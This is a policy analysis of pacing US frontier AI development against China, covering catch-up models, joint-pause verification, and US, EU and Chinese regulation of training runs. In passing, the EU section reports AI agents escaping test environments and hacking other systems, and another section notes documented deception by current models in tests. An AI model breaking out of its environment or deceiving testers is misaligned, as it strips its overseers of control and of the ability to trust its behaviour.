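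Developers abroad probably aren't fully independent of US developers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that pacing US development would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and worse methods to steal. *America First* considers whether the United States could slow the whole world without a treaty, but acknowledges that this is speculation. There is too little direct evidence on copying for either paper to estimate how large the effect would be.

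Critics think even a modest slowdown would concede too much. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that the race can be won either by supplying the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. Leavy notes that people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months, and fears that Amodei's plan would stop American developers from competing. But the strongest American models were closed before anyone proposed slowing down. Leavy's objection here is to inspections and recalls, which developers of open-weight models can't easily accommodate, rather than to slower development.

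The argument about superintelligence depends on whether China could stay ahead after overtaking the United States. In one of Gan's scenarios, the leader halts for 36 months and the follower passes it after 12. When the leader restarts, the chips it has accumulated give it eight times the research capacity it had before the halt. It then develops AI that surpasses human scientists in every field in less than four months, before the follower does. But this scenario assumes that the follower does research at only 13 percent of the leader's speed. With Parrack's figure of 53 percent, under the same equations, the follower would reach that level within about 28 months, before the leader restarts.

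A three-year American halt would therefore be a gamble on Chinese weakness. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) rejects a pause for a related reason, calling it a blunder to stop and later resume from a worse position. Leicht is more sympathetic to pacing, because a government can speed up again when it is comfortable with security. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in one model would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and logistics also matter. If a short Chinese lead would do little harm, the United States could safely slow down for longer than these calculations suggest.

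Parrack thinks the United States could slow down and still keep its main advantage, which is computing power rather than a few months' lead in research. American companies could give up part of their lead to work on safety, then match Chinese research with a fraction of their own chips. If China put half of its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left as China for everything else. It could use the remainder for AI workers or cyber defence even if the two countries' models were equally good.

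Parrack also suggests that a steadier pace might lose no time overall, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months. That seems reasonable for a delay of a few weeks, but avoiding accidents can hardly make up for a delay of a year.

The computing advantage is a better argument for slowing down than for stopping, because a halted laboratory isn't using its chips for research. The argument is also weaker if China pools its chips. Parrack says each American laboratory could match half of China's computing power with a small fraction of its own. But on the estimates given earlier, matching half of the computing power inside China would have taken more than half of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

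The way a leader slows down may matter as much as how long it does so. Gan compares several policies in a scenario in which AI is already speeding up AI research and the follower keeps racing. The percentages are the chance of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI anywhere in the world:

| American policy | If the first country to finish ends the danger everywhere | If each country stays dangerous until it finishes |
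|---|---|---|
| Race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pause for 12 months and do safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Limit capability research to 5% of computing power, with 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Use only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Cap the monthly risk | 97% | 99% |

The high starting risk is an assumption, so only the comparison between rows is informative. The last two policies make the leader safer but raise the overall risk to the world. They slow the leader mostly near the end, when the models are most dangerous, and the follower catches up with weaker safety research. Lifland and colleagues list both policies as options, and Amodei's waiting period works much like the limit on using new models. Gan didn't test their exact proposals, but the result is a reason to slow down early rather than late if China is not taking part.

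Any American slowdown looks worse in the right-hand column, where the leader's success does nothing to prevent a later Chinese accident. The 12-month pause barely helps there, though it looks best in the left-hand column.

### If the United States also blocks copying

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that today's lag is a poor guide to how large the gap would be if American developers slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into two parts. The homegrown part comes from Chinese chips, talent and data. The part derived from the United States comes from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning staff and the use of American models in research. They give distillation the most attention because it may contribute a lot and is comparatively easy to stop.

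They are right that followers with the same six-month lag can be very different, as the tables above show. But their division doesn't quite match the one in Gan's model. A smuggled Nvidia chip is American, but it keeps working after American developers stop, so in a slowdown it counts as part of the follower's own research. Returning researchers also keep their skills. Distillation, however, helps less as the student model catches up with the teacher.

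Gan estimates how much time various restrictions would gain if the leader halted. The last row is the 20-month figure from above:

| Restriction on the follower | Catch-up time in months |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Its research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 |
| Its own research is 25% slower | 13.5 |
| Spillover closes the gap half as fast | 14.9 |
| No spillover at all | About 20 |

Halving the spillover rate gains only three months, because the follower does the last and slowest part of catching up mostly by itself. Large gains require blocking almost all spillover, which nobody knows how to do. American companies would have to keep their models away from Chinese developers while selling them to millions of other customers, and China would still have the outputs it had already collected. Developers who lost access would also look for substitutes.

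The best restriction depends on the follower. If the follower is six months behind and would take 12 months to catch up, a 10 percent cut in either spillover or the follower's own research gains the leader about 0.6 months. For the stronger follower that would catch up in seven months, a 10 percent cut in its own research still gains 0.6 months, but the same cut in spillover gains only about three days. If Parrack's estimates are right, chip controls are the better tool, and a campaign against distillation would gain much less time than its supporters expect.

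Amodei wants both kinds of restriction. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the September essay asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chip-making equipment to China, and to act against smuggling and the remote use of data centres abroad. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that the November essay backs three bills for this purpose: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Mowshowitz also supports the bills and agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

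Anthropic earlier claimed that such measures could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, which is much more than these calculations suggest they could achieve within a year or so. But chip controls would have a larger effect in a slowdown that lasted several years. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity gains little in the first year because the follower starts with the same chips.

Security against theft may be more urgent than any of this. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if another country can take much of it overnight by stealing model weights or research secrets. Parrack doubts that American laboratories are on course to stop a determined government, but thinks a slowdown would give them time to improve their defences. If a theft succeeded during the slowdown, the thief could catch up almost immediately.

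*America First* mentions another way to reduce copying, which is to release new capabilities more slowly without necessarily slowing the work inside the laboratories. Chinese developers would have less to distill, and the American lead would probably grow. This would suit a government worried mainly about China. It would not help with the danger Amodei describes, of AI systems escaping their developers' control, because an unreleased model can escape too.

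### If China slows down as well

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, mainly to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. Lifland argues that making the risk from superintelligence very small would take many years of slowing down, much longer than the American lead. In this proposal, the United States would resume research only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race. It would then go as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. The AI Futures Project calls this fallback Plan B.

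AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario of the group's preferred course, Plan A, which it recommends but does not predict. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. As Gan summarises the plan, they agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of the best human experts, and start again in 2040. Inspectors count each side's chips, and training takes place only in data centres that they audit.

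A joint pause is safer than a pause by the United States alone, mostly because it can last longer. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause reduces the risk of catastrophe from 80 percent to 29 percent if only the Americans pause, and to 27 percent if the follower pauses too. If the Americans pause alone for more than 12 months, the follower overtakes them, but a 24-month joint pause reduces the risk to 7 percent. These figures again assume that the first country to finish ends the danger. If it doesn't, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is still 79 percent, unless the follower does more safety research than Gan assumes.

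Each country would still be tempted to cheat. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, uses game theory to explain why slowing down alone does not work and how each side could check on the other. Gan puts numbers on the temptation by giving each country a score for every outcome:

| | The other country pauses | The other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
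| This country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without inspections, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race and score 1.0 instead of the 2.5 each would get if both kept the agreement. With inspections, a country that discovers cheating can restart its own programme. The cheat then scores 1.0 if discovered in time and 3.2 if not. A 32 percent chance of discovery in time is enough to remove the gain from cheating, because the expected score is 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, the same as from keeping the agreement. The scores are invented, and deterring a government that cared more about winning would take a higher chance of discovery.

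"In time" means before a cheating follower draws level, and that period shrinks during the pause. Both countries keep buying chips to serve customers, and they could later turn these to secret research. A follower that would have needed 12 months to catch up at the start needs 8.6 after a year of pause and 5.7 after two. Inspectors have to find cheating faster and faster, at a rising cost. With Gan's costs, the inspections become more expensive than the agreement is worth after about 19 months:

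| Assumption | Month until which the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | It cannot start |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Spillover supplies 41% of the follower's progress instead of 81% | 2.5 |

Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, longer than any of these. Cheaper inspections would help. A limit on new chips would also help, since growth in computing power is the only reason the catch-up time shrinks. But the limit would also restrict ordinary AI services, and both countries would give up more by signing.

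The last row is the most worrying, because Parrack's estimates put Chinese dependence on spillover even lower, at about 25 percent. At that level, Gan's agreement could barely start. The same evidence suggests that an American slowdown would be risky and that a joint one would be harder to enforce. But if inspections cost half of Gan's figure, an agreement could start even with a follower that had as much computing power as the leader.

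China would also have to want an agreement that keeps it in second place. Gan's example assumes that each country would gain half the control over AI in an open race. If China expected only 40 percent, it would have less to gain from cooperation, and the agreement could last only about three months.

China's commerce ministry criticised Amodei's September essay within days, and Stan reports that Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script. The essay asked for both cooperation and tighter chip controls, and Amodei still wants the United States to keep those controls while it negotiates. Lifland would start with a pause and use a wider set of measures against China only if talks failed. Gan's model favours Amodei's approach in one respect, because a weaker follower needs more time to profit from cheating. But the model leaves out resentment, and the Chinese government may not sign anything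 while its companies can't buy the chips they want.

The United States and China have made some progress on smaller matters, such as an agreement on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. This is far short of counting each other's chips, but both sides would need a channel like this to deal with a suspected violation.

A joint pause by the US and China would also leave out developers in other countries. Mistral was behind the best Chinese developers in October. With a lag of 12 months and 80 percent dependence on spillover, it would catch up with a halted frontier in about two years, well within Plan A's five-year pause. Mistral would need more chips to go further, and a long agreement between Washington and Beijing would have to cover other countries before their developers got that far.

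## Which governments can approve or block a large training run?

The United States, the European Union and China all allow developers to start a large training run without permission. Their powers apply mainly later, when a developer wants to release the finished model or send it abroad. One bill before Congress would change this for American developers, but it has little chance of passing soon.

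A government can intervene at five stages. It can refuse to let a company build a data centre, forbid a training run, limit how the company uses the finished model internally, block the model's release, or restrict its export. A rule on release would do little to slow the leader's research, because a developer that cannot release a model can still use it to build the next one. Only rules on the first three stages could cause the kind of halt or slowdown that Gan's model describes.

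| Stage | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a data centre | Local permits | Local permits | Local permits, and state approval for imported American chips |
| Starting a run | No permission needed | Notice to the Commission above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | No permission needed |
| Internal use | Some reporting under California law | Mostly exempt | Exempt |
| Release | Voluntary review | Safety duties; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Registration and security review |
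| Export | Licences, on a disputed legal basis | No rule aimed at models | Registration now, licences under a draft |

### Data centres and the start of a run

Every large data centre needs land, a grid connection and environmental permits, so local authorities can often stop one, whatever the owner plans to train there. Futurism has reported that New York became the first American state to ban AI data centres. In March 2026, U.S. Senator Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would bar companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed an AI safety law. It would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without such laws.

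A ban on building data centres would take a long time to stop a training run, because companies would keep the ones they already have. OpenAI alone was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than eight times as many as a year-long programme the size of Grok 4's would need.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government when they were training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Companies also had to share test results, but the order gave officials no power to block a run. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold. Large developers must publish their safety plans and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, but they do not need the state's permission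 to train.

The US government has more control over a training run in Abu Dhabi than over one in Texas. The Commerce Department can refuse to license the chips for a foreign data centre. In May 2025 it also warned companies that they might need a licence to supply advanced chips, or computing services that use them, if they knew a Chinese customer would train models for weapons or military intelligence. No federal law gives the department comparable power over an American company training a model in the United States.

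### The June shutdown

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to cut off access to two finished models. On 12 June, three days after Claude Fable 5's public release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any "foreign person" in the world. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June.

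*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble before the order. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to the Treasury secretary. It is unclear whether anyone outside Amazon checked them. According to Anthropic, Lutnick's letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern".

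The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its "deemed export" rules, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. Whether the rules cover a foreigner typing questions into a hosted model is unsettled, since the software never leaves the country, as noted in a Harvard Law Review analysis. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's legal authority.

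The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it restricted internal use as well as sales, though it did not forbid the company to train any model. A laboratory whose foreign researchers cannot use its best model would develop the next one more slowly, especially if the model writes much of the code. If the courts accept the government's reading, export law could slow research at an American laboratory without any new act of Congress. It would be a poor way to do that, because it would stop only the company's foreign researchers.

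Rasser wants Congress to replace such improvised orders with a permanent agency that reviews the security risks of frontier models, with its own emergency powers and a path towards recognising allies' reviews. To the usual objection that industry would capture such an agency, Rasser replies that a form of capture already occurred in June, when one company's unvalidated claims about another's product determined what the public could use.

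### Voluntary agreements and release bills

The Trump administration's other measures in 2026 were voluntary. Its review framework lets developers submit models for government review, but they can legally decline. At the end of September, Trump announced a safety accord that six companies signed. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), the announcement followed a meeting with executives including Elon Musk, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Trump also backed more data centres at the same time, so the accord did little to move towards fewer or smaller training runs.

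*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes Senate talks on a firmer measure between the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws, possibly including California's rule on internal use.

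The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests, and by mid-September they had published no text. Even in its strongest form, the draft would apply only to a model's release, so a company could finish a training run, fail the review, and keep the model for its own research.

An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, works in a similar way. It would forbid companies to deploy an advanced model without going through a testing programme at the Energy Department, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations, though Congress Docket notes that the energy secretary could propose another definition for Congress to approve. The programme would also have to develop options for managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization",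 according to the text on congress.wiki. Congress would have to pass another law to put any of these options into effect.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft in the House, is milder. According to LawAI, a legal research group, it would require frontier companies to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, much as California does. It would also let CAISI set up a system for independent companies to regularly audit the developers' precautions.

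### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill that would apply to training itself is H.R. 10538 in the House, which Sanders and Casar unveiled on 23 September. It contains a permanent ban and a temporary pause.

The permanent ban applies to artificial superintelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines this as a system that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, or one that could plan and execute an attack that wiped out humanity or stripped it of power. An earlier summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used a broader definition that included systems that only match human performance or could easily be modified to match it.

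The pause applies to "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations. It would begin at once and end only when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, according to Stan. Roll Call adds that companies would have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The department would therefore know about a training run before it started, and a company without a charter could not lawfully begin one.

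This threshold would cover many more models than the one in the 2025 Senate bill. At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 H100s reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 29 days, and the 3,800 Blackwells that trained Mistral Large 4 would need about a month. By available estimates, GPT-4, from 2023, used twice that much training compute, while DeepSeek-V3.1, which matched Grok 3, used well below it. The secretary could cover such efficient models by lowering the threshold, which the bill allows the department to adjust as the technology advances.

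The pause could last about as long as a follower needs to catch up. Creating a cabinet department and writing its first rules would probably take at least a year. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a much smaller agency, opened a year after Congress created it in 2010. By Parrack's and Gan's figures, a Chinese developer six months behind would match the best American models in seven to 12 months if American frontier development stopped.

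People who break the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", or forced dissolution. Wilkins reports that employees could also lose the right to work in the industry for ten years, and that laboratories would have to give the secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres.

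The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. Developers have documented deception by current models in tests, so this is a serious drafting problem. A department could set a minimum level for each trait, but until it did, companies would not know which of their existing products were legal.

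Its geographical reach is less clear. The sponsors' summary forbids any "person or entity" to develop superintelligence and does not mention where the work takes place. American courts presume that a law applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. Without such a provision, prosecutors might struggle to punish an American company for a run in Abu Dhabi, though they could argue that staff in California had directed it. However, a company that also wanted to build or sell advanced AI at home would need a charter, and the department could try to use that charter to set conditions on the company's work abroad.

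A foreign company that trains abroad on American chips would be even harder to regulate. For these cases, Sanders and Casar propose international agreements, coordination with allies and policies such as export controls. In practice this would mean refusing to sell more chips, which would not stop anyone from training on chips they already had.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, but that it faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won a majority in November's elections, and Wilkins thinks the bill is gaining support, though it is unclear whether more moderate Democrats will back it. Trump could also veto it. In early December the American measures stood as follows:

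| Measure | Stage | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export and internal use | Public access to Fable 5 restored on 30 June |
| Review framework | Release | Voluntary |
| September accord | Safety promises | Voluntary, with six signatories |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Release | Not passed |
| Great American AI Act | Transparency and audits | Discussion draft |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Release | Introduced in 2025, not passed |
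| Data Center Moratorium Act | Building | Introduced in March, not passed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Training and release | Introduced in September, not passed |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Supporters would have to introduce these bills again in the new Congress.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the same figure the Sanders bill uses, poses "systemic risk". This brings extra duties, but the developer does not need a licence. The developer must test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The European Commission can also put a model trained with less compute in this category if it is capable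 enough, and a developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk.

The law comes closest to regulating training through its notice requirement, but the Commission cannot use the notice to forbid a run. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve chips for a large run well in advance, so they usually know before training ends that they will cross it. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats the start of the large pretraining run as the start of the model's lifecycle and expects developers to assess risks from then on.

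The duties depend on whether the developer places the model on the EU market, not on where it trained the model. Selling access through an app or a programming interface counts, as does publishing the weights for download. If Cunningham's estimate of 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is right, Kimi K3 is above the threshold, and Moonshot has the same duties as a French company with a model of that size. A company that trained an equally large model in Paris and used it only for research would have almost none of these duties.

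The Act is designed this way for legal and practical reasons. The EU based most of it on its power to harmonise rules for the single market, and the law follows the pattern of European product-safety rules, which apply to a toy or a machine wherever it is made. In practice, the Commission cannot send inspectors into a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia, but it can threaten to bar the resulting model from the European market.

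A developer can avoid the duties by staying out of the EU market. Under the guidelines, if a company publishes a model's weights but clearly excludes use in the EU, anyone else who builds the model into a European product takes on the developer's obligations. This gives European customers some protection but does not restrict the training run.

The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission got the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to Forkast, the Commission has sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies under Article 91 of the Act.

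Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The investigations may show how far the Commission's powers reach before a model is released. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission could do little about a dangerous model that a company kept for itself. Even if they are wrong, the Commission would have some authority over internal use but no power to stop a training run.

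South Korea also sets safety requirements for large models without requiring developers to get approval before training them. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies these requirements to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

### China

China controls release more tightly than the United States or the EU. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes any general chatbot. The company applies through the local branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which can delay the release until it is satisfied. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services.

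The review mostly covers what the model writes. The official standard lists 31 kinds of risk, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". A company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that it should not answer. The standard doesn't test whether a model could hack a company network or improve itself. A company can usually fix a failure with filters or more post-training.

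China's generative AI rules do not apply to companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally without registering it. The rules require training data to come from lawful sources but do not limit compute.

But Beijing would hardly need an AI law to stop a particular run. It already decides which American chips companies may import, and it has great influence over banks, electricity suppliers and the large technology companies. A founder who received an informal instruction to stop would have little chance of fighting it in court. So of the three, China may have the strongest practical power over training, although it has not chosen to use that power to stop a run.

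In the newest Chinese measure, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The American order in June, by contrast, treated foreigners' access to models on American servers as an export.

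The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, so it would not cover Kimi K3. Future open-source exports would go through simplified licensing, but even that could let Beijing delay the open-weight models that many other countries use as an alternative to American ones. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the draft was to prevent misuse.

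The list is still a draft, but ChinaTalk reported that until a final version takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. This could affect training as well as sales, because a developer that trains in a rented data centre abroad may have to send its model and methods out of the country. By ChinaTalk's estimate, such data centres hold more than a third of China's computing power. If officials treat this transfer as an export, China would gain a formal say over its companies' training runs abroad, which it does not yet have over their runs at home.

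## Would a US approval rule move training runs to other countries?

An American approval rule would probably move few training runs abroad if officials decided quickly and usually approved them. If decisions took six months or refusals were common, moving could be worthwhile, but mainly for a developer that could still sell the finished model in the United States. In the clearest case of relocation so far, Chinese companies went abroad to get American chips, whereas an American company would be moving away from most of the world's chip supply.

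### Four possible responses

An American company could train abroad. A foreign company could take the lead while American ones wait for permission. A company could keep its runs just under the threshold, or everyone could comply. This table shows what each response requires, for a programme the size of Grok 4's:

| | American company trains abroad | Foreign company takes the lead | Company stays under the threshold | Everyone complies |
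|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 200,000 H100-equivalents abroad for a year | As many, and more each year | Fewer for the final run | No change |
| Power | About 0.3 GW at a foreign site | About 0.3 GW, rising | No change | No change |
| Staff | Can work remotely, unless the law covers them | Researchers who can invent as well as copy | People who can get more from less compute | Extra staff for tests and applications |
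| Capital | Higher rents, or billions for a new site | Billions a year, with no leader to copy | No change | 1 to 2 percent more, plus the cost of waiting |
| US market | Needed by most companies | Useful, but a large home market may do | Kept | Kept |
| Freedom from US law | Essential, and hard to get | Needed for its chips | Not needed | Not needed |

A developer could move a single run abroad much more easily than a whole company. According to Epoch AI's customs figures, countries other than the United States and China have received about 18 percent of AI computing power since 2022, or roughly 3.6 million H100-equivalents. A programme the size of Grok 4's would need about 6 percent of that capacity. Moving all the computing OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would have taken almost half.

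Some of the foreign capacity also belongs to American companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71 percent of the world's AI computing power. A developer that rented a Norwegian data centre from one of them would still depend on a company subject to American law. The developer would also have to move its headquarters and many of its staff, since a run directed from California might still fall under American law.

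A foreign company could take the lead even if no US company moved its training runs abroad. It would only have to keep working while US companies waited for approval, and its chances would depend on how much of its progress comes from copying them.

The easiest way to avoid the rule would be to stay under the threshold, as Nvidia did under the export rules with its H800 and H20 chips. A developer limited to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would have a fifth of Grok 4's estimated compute. A model that would have scored 70 percent with Grok 4's compute would score 57 percent with a fifth of it, according to the equation that Mertens and colleagues fitted to test scores. At the rate of progress they measured, better methods would make up the fivefold difference in about a year and a half, though companies without a limit would improve too.

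A developer might also try to divide a large run into smaller ones, for example by training a model to just under the threshold, releasing it, and continuing to train it later. An approval law would need to specify whether the compute from all these runs counts toward a single total. American officials faced a similar problem in November 2026, when they limited the computing power that a data centre abroad may provide to Chinese companies without a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to the combined total of "linked data centers", which share work over a network.

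That limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 has about 16,000 units, so the limit is about 750 H100s. Pretraining a model the size of Kimi K3 on 750 H100s would take two and a half years. A Chinese company could still spread small experiments over many separate sites, but sites joined for one large run would probably count as linked.

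### The cost of complying

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated in 2025 that safety rules would add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of a training run. Alexander guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, spent about $5 million and $15 million a year. With higher salaries, the same work might cost OpenAI $25 million. Alexander guessed that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most 0.1 percent. People at AI companies said most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total of about 1 percent. Alexander allowed another 1 percent for future rules, such as outside audits and location checks on chips.

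If the United States can train a model ten times as large as China's best, a 2 percent rise in cost reduces that advantage to about 9.8 times (10 ÷ 1.02). Alexander also equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of compute adds the same amount of time to the lead, the 2 percent rise shortens the lead by three to six days.

The estimate depends on the size of the run. Testing that costs $25 million would add 2.5 percent to the cost of a $1 billion run. Alexander considers a case in which the true cost is 10 percent and ten such rules accumulate. If their costs add up, training costs double and the advantage falls to fivefold. That would still reduce the advantage less than letting China buy advanced American chips freely, which would cut it to about twofold on the figures Alexander cites.

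However, Alexander was estimating the cost of rules that require companies to publish safety plans, test their models and report what they find. The 1 percent includes some delay from testing, but not waiting for a government's permission or being refused. A three-month wait could reduce the lead by at least 15 times as much as the 2 percent rise in costs would.

Whether the loss grows over time depends on when a developer may apply for approval. If it can apply for its next run while the current one is still going, a three-month wait delays its schedule once, by at most three months. If it can apply only after finishing a model, the wait adds three months to every cycle. A developer that would otherwise produce a model every six months would then take nine, which cuts its rate to two-thirds of what it was.

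In the simple version of Gan's model, if the follower starts six months behind and gets 80 percent of its progress from spillover, that lower speed would shrink the American lead towards 3.5 months. If the follower gets 25 percent of its progress from spillover, it would overtake the United States after about 33 months. Letting developers apply early would therefore protect much of the American lead without making the review less strict.

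### An example in dollars and months

In this example, which uses invented figures, an American developer has enough chips for a programme the size of Grok 4's. Developing the model costs $4 billion, so a 2 percent compliance cost is $80 million. The model would earn $500 million a month after running costs and be out of date a year after its planned release. Each month of delay loses that $500 million and wastes another $100 million, because some of the chips can't be put to equally good use.

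The developer could instead rent an existing site abroad. This takes four months to arrange and adds $1 billion for rent and staff. Half of the model's income comes from American customers.

| Response | Months of delay | Total cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Comply, with immediate approval | 0 | 0.1 |
| Comply, with a three-month wait | 3 | 1.9 |
| Comply, with a six-month wait | 6 | 3.7 |
| Apply and be refused | No release | 7.3 |
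| Train abroad and still sell in the United States | 4 | 3.4 |
| Train abroad and lose American customers | 4 | 5.4 |

For this one model, moving is cheaper than waiting if the wait is longer than five and a half months, or almost nine months if the developer would lose its American customers by moving. If the wait is only three months, moving is still cheaper when the chance of refusal is above 28 percent, or above 65 percent if the developer would lose those customers.

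A company that expects to train many models has more reason to move, because it has to arrange the foreign site only once. If every model faces a three-month wait, training three in the United States costs $5.6 billion in compliance and delay. Training all three abroad costs $5.4 billion, since only the first is late. But if the United States bars the models from its market, moving costs $13.4 billion and is never cheaper than staying. A rule that covers sales as well as training would remove most of the incentive to leave, at least for a company with many American customers.

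The example also assumes that a large enough foreign site is already available. If the company had to build one, which could easily take two years, this model would be out of date before training began. Building abroad would make sense only for a company that expected refusals or long delays to continue for years.

### Chinese companies that train abroad

Chinese companies have shown that a developer can train models abroad and keep almost everything else at home. The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asia. According to Reuters, they leased space in data centres that non-Chinese companies owned and operated. Such training had increased steadily since April 2025, when the US government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip. OODA Loop quoted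 a data centre operator in Singapore who called it "an obvious choice" and pointed out that it was legal.

A director of the data centre company GDS explained to Asia Times that the arrangement worked because American rules covered the shipment of chips but not the movement of data or finished models across borders. Chinese companies could rent computing power or install their own server cabinets, then use the trained models in China. These rentals make up more than a third of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's computing power.

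The US government was slow to respond. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that a US agency was mapping these rentals after the release of Kimi K3 drew attention to them. The new licensing rule took effect on 19 November, 19 months after the H20 restrictions, which would be long enough to complete several training runs.

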